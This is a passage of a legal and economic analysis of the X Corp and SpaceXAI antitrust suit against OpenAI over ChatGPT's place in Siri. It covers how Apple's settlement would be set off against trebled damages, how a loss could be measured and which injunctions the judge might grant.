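Co-defendants in antitrust cases sometimes partly get around this by signing a judgment-sharing agreement, which sets each one's share in advance. A defendant that settles must then get the plaintiff to promise to subtract that share from any later judgment. Nobody has said publicly whether Apple and OpenAI signed such an agreement. If they did, the settlement should contain that promise, and the judge would have had less reason to find the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, as Law360 reported he did.

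### Deducting what Apple paid

OpenAI would still benefit from any money Apple has paid, because a plaintiff can't collect twice for the same loss. Courts reduce the judgment by the amount of the settlement, a reduction called setoff. How much OpenAI would owe depends heavily on whether they subtract the settlement before or after trebling the damages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X Corp and SpaceXAI prove a loss of $1 billion and that Apple paid them $400 million.

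- **Deducting after trebling:** the $1 billion becomes $3 billion, and taking off $400 million leaves OpenAI owing **$2.6 billion**.
- **Deducting before trebling:** the $1 billion falls to $600 million, which then becomes **$1.8 billion**.

Courts generally deduct settlements after trebling the damages. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957), the Second Circuit in *Hydrolevel v. American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (1980) and the Fourth Circuit in *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982). The Fifth Circuit has no equally well-known decision on the order of the calculation, but it does hold antitrust conspirators jointly and severally liable, as in *Sciambra v. Graham News* (1990). Pittman would very probably follow the other courts.

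Courts deduct a settlement after tripling the damages because the Clayton Act grants three times the damages the plaintiff sustained, and a later payment doesn't change how much it lost. Deducting first would also punish plaintiffs for settling, because each dollar they accepted would reduce their award at trial by three dollars. If Apple had paid the full $1 billion in this example, deducting first would leave OpenAI owing nothing, while deducting afterwards would leave it owing $2 billion.

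### If Apple paid little or nothing

Any payment Apple made to settle would reduce what OpenAI owes, but only to the extent that it covers the loss OpenAI is liable for. Apple also settled claims about the App Store and its alleged smartphone monopoly, so X Corp and SpaceXAI could argue that part of any payment was for those claims.

| What Apple gave (all figures invented) | What OpenAI would owe on a $1 billion loss |
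|---|---|
| $400 million, all for the ChatGPT deal | $2.6 billion |
| $400 million, half of it for other claims | $2.8 billion |
| Commercial terms that the judge values at $100 million | $2.9 billion |
| Nothing | $3 billion |

Commercial terms would cause OpenAI the most trouble. A promise of faster app reviews would have some value to SpaceXAI but no set price, and the plaintiffs would have an incentive to argue that it was worthless. OpenAI would want an economist to estimate its value. If Apple gave something to SpaceX under a separate contract, OpenAI would also have to show that it was compensation for the two plaintiffs' loss.

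If OpenAI lost, it would therefore need to learn something about the settlement, which it has so far failed to see, to work out setoff (how much the settlement should reduce the verdict). This differs from the reason it gave in September for wanting to see the settlement, and would be much stronger once there was a verdict to reduce.

Pittman could handle this without revealing much of the agreement. The judge normally does the calculation after the trial, so the jury doesn't need to see the agreement. If Apple paid cash for the ChatGPT claims alone, he could tell OpenAI's lawyers the amount and keep the rest secret. If Apple paid nothing and promised nothing, a sworn statement saying so might be enough. Commercial terms would be harder to keep from OpenAI, because its lawyers can't dispute the value of a promise they haven't read.

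Even a large settlement from Apple wouldn't help OpenAI much. Apple would have to have paid $1.5 billion to halve the bill in the example, and it would probably have told its shareholders about a payment that large.

### What do the plaintiffs say they lost?

The billions of dollars that the plaintiffs want may be the total after damages are tripled. JURIST wrote that treble damages "could represent billions of dollars". If the total is already tripled, the plaintiffs need to prove a loss only a third as large.

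X Corp and SpaceXAI say the ChatGPT deal deprived Grok of paying customers and of the prompts needed to improve it. X Corp's own loss has to come from people who, without the deal, would have used X more or paid for it because of Grok.

OpenAI can repeat at trial that the alleged harm is speculative, but the plaintiffs don't need an exact figure. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), a cinema owner's case against film distributors, the Supreme Court said that a jury can't guess at damages but can make a reasonable estimate when the defendant's conduct has made precision impossible.

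By a rough calculation, a loss of $1 billion would mean Grok missed out on about 2.5 million people who would otherwise have paid for it from December 2024, when ChatGPT reached Siri, until March 2027. Grok's main paid plan cost $30 a month when the suit began. If half of that was left after the cost of answering the customer's questions, which is a guess, each lost subscriber would have cost the company about $400 over those 27 months.

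That is a lot of people, given that ChatGPT, then far more popular than Grok, reportedly had about 20 million paying subscribers worldwide in spring 2025. The plaintiffs could bring the number down by adding lost advertising on X and future profits. Lost users who paid nothing are harder to count as a loss, because they cost money to serve. The law compensates for lost profit rather than lost popularity, and xAI was spending much more than it earned.

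### How could an economist measure the loss?

The Fifth Circuit described two usual methods of estimating damages in *Lehrman v. Gulf Oil* (1974), a case brought by a petrol station operator. An economist can compare the business before and after the violation, or use a similar business that the violation didn't affect as a yardstick.

Grok's iPhone performance before and after the ChatGPT integration can hardly be compared, because its iPhone app came out in January 2025, a month after the integration.

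A yardstick looks more promising. The ordinary iPhone 15 and the iPhone 15 Pro went on sale on the same day in 2023, but only the Pro can run the ChatGPT integration. If owners of the two phones were otherwise alike and the Pro owners downloaded Grok less often, that would be decent evidence that ChatGPT's place in Siri took customers from Grok. But Pro owners spent more on their phones and are probably keener on new technology, which might make them more likely to download both chatbots. Android phones are a worse yardstick because many come with Gemini.

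The Fifth Circuit is strict about such comparisons. In *Eleven Line v. North Texas State Soccer Association* (2000), a jury awarded damages to the owner of an indoor football arena after the local association discouraged teams from playing there. The appeals court overturned the award because the owner hadn't shown that the arena it used for comparison was similar enough to its own.

The economist has to estimate how Grok would have done in a Siri that offered ChatGPT and other chatbots, because Apple was allowed to add ChatGPT and the alleged violation was agreeing to keep the others out. Even a perfect comparison of the two iPhones wouldn't measure that. Grok would still have competed with ChatGPT, which was better known, and possibly with Gemini. It would have won only some of the customers ChatGPT didn't keep, and the plaintiffs can't claim damages for the ones ChatGPT would have kept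 anyway.

The economist also needs a date on which Grok could have started. OpenAI says there is no such date, because Grok couldn't have worked there. 9to5Mac quoted Magistrate Judge Ray as writing in January that the plaintiffs still had "ample opportunities to develop evidence" about this in discovery. Even if Grok could have worked, Apple would have needed months to test it. Apple might also have removed Grok in July 2025 over the antisemitic messages, or in January 2026 over the sexualised pictures. Testing or removal would shorten the period for which the plaintiffs can claim.

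The lost prompts are even harder to value. One measure is what it would have cost to pay people to write and rank a similar number of prompts, but that figure would be modest because useful training sets can be quite small. Another is how much more Grok would have earned if the prompts had made it a better product, but estimating that requires a long chain of guesses.

Large antitrust awards can shrink greatly after an appeals court reviews this kind of estimate. In 1980 a jury found that AT&T had cost MCI, a smaller telephone company, $600 million, which became $1.8 billion after trebling. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit threw out some of MCI's claims and ordered a new trial on damages, because the estimate hadn't separated losses caused by illegal conduct from those caused by ordinary competition. The second jury found a loss of $37.8 million. X Corp and SpaceXAI have the same problem if their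 economist's figure includes the effect of App Store rankings and the jury blames OpenAI only for the ChatGPT deal.

### What could Pittman order OpenAI to change?

X Corp and xAI also asked for a permanent injunction, a court order barring Apple and OpenAI from continuing the alleged conduct. Pittman, not the jury, would decide whether to grant one against OpenAI. Under *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), the plaintiffs would have to show that reduced competition threatens to harm them in the future, not only that the deal harmed them in 2025.

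The obvious order would bar OpenAI from enforcing any promise by Apple to keep other chatbots out of Siri. Pittman could also bar OpenAI from making similar deals with other phone makers for some years, or from punishing a phone maker for adding Grok, for example by giving it worse terms.

The plaintiffs might also ask for data. In September 2025 Judge Mehta banned exclusive deals for Google's search engine and Gemini and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. X Corp and SpaceXAI could ask for iPhone owners' prompts on similar grounds. That would be much more intrusive than ending an exclusive clause, because people who asked ChatGPT about their health through Siri never agreed to let Musk's companies read their questions. Pittman would also have to explain why a company should get this data when it had only a small share of the market and was already making competitive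 models.

An injunction against OpenAI ordinarily couldn't bind Apple. Under the federal rules, an injunction covers the parties, their staff and agents, and anyone who knows about the order and actively works with them to break it. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), the Supreme Court struck out the part of an injunction that covered a company's parent, because the parent hadn't been a party to the case. Apple is no longer a party to this one. It couldn't help OpenAI enforce a banned clause, but it could still decide that it didn't want Grok and leave Siri as it was.

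The injunction would help Grok only if OpenAI's contract kept it out, which the jury also has to decide when it rules on liability. Cancelling a written promise could make a real difference if the plaintiffs win because of that promise, but if they win on weaker evidence, Apple may well behave the same way afterwards.

Siri also relies much less on ChatGPT than it did in 2025, so the disadvantage to Grok that X Corp and xAI complained about is smaller, and an order about Siri would do less to help. If Apple lets Claude or Grok into Siri before the trial, OpenAI can argue that the court has nothing left to forbid.

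That argument might not succeed, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953) that a judge can forbid conduct that has already stopped if the plaintiff shows a real danger that it will happen again. A ban on exclusive deals with any phone maker, including Samsung, could matter more to SpaceXAI than an order about Siri, but Pittman would need evidence that OpenAI was likely to seek such a deal.
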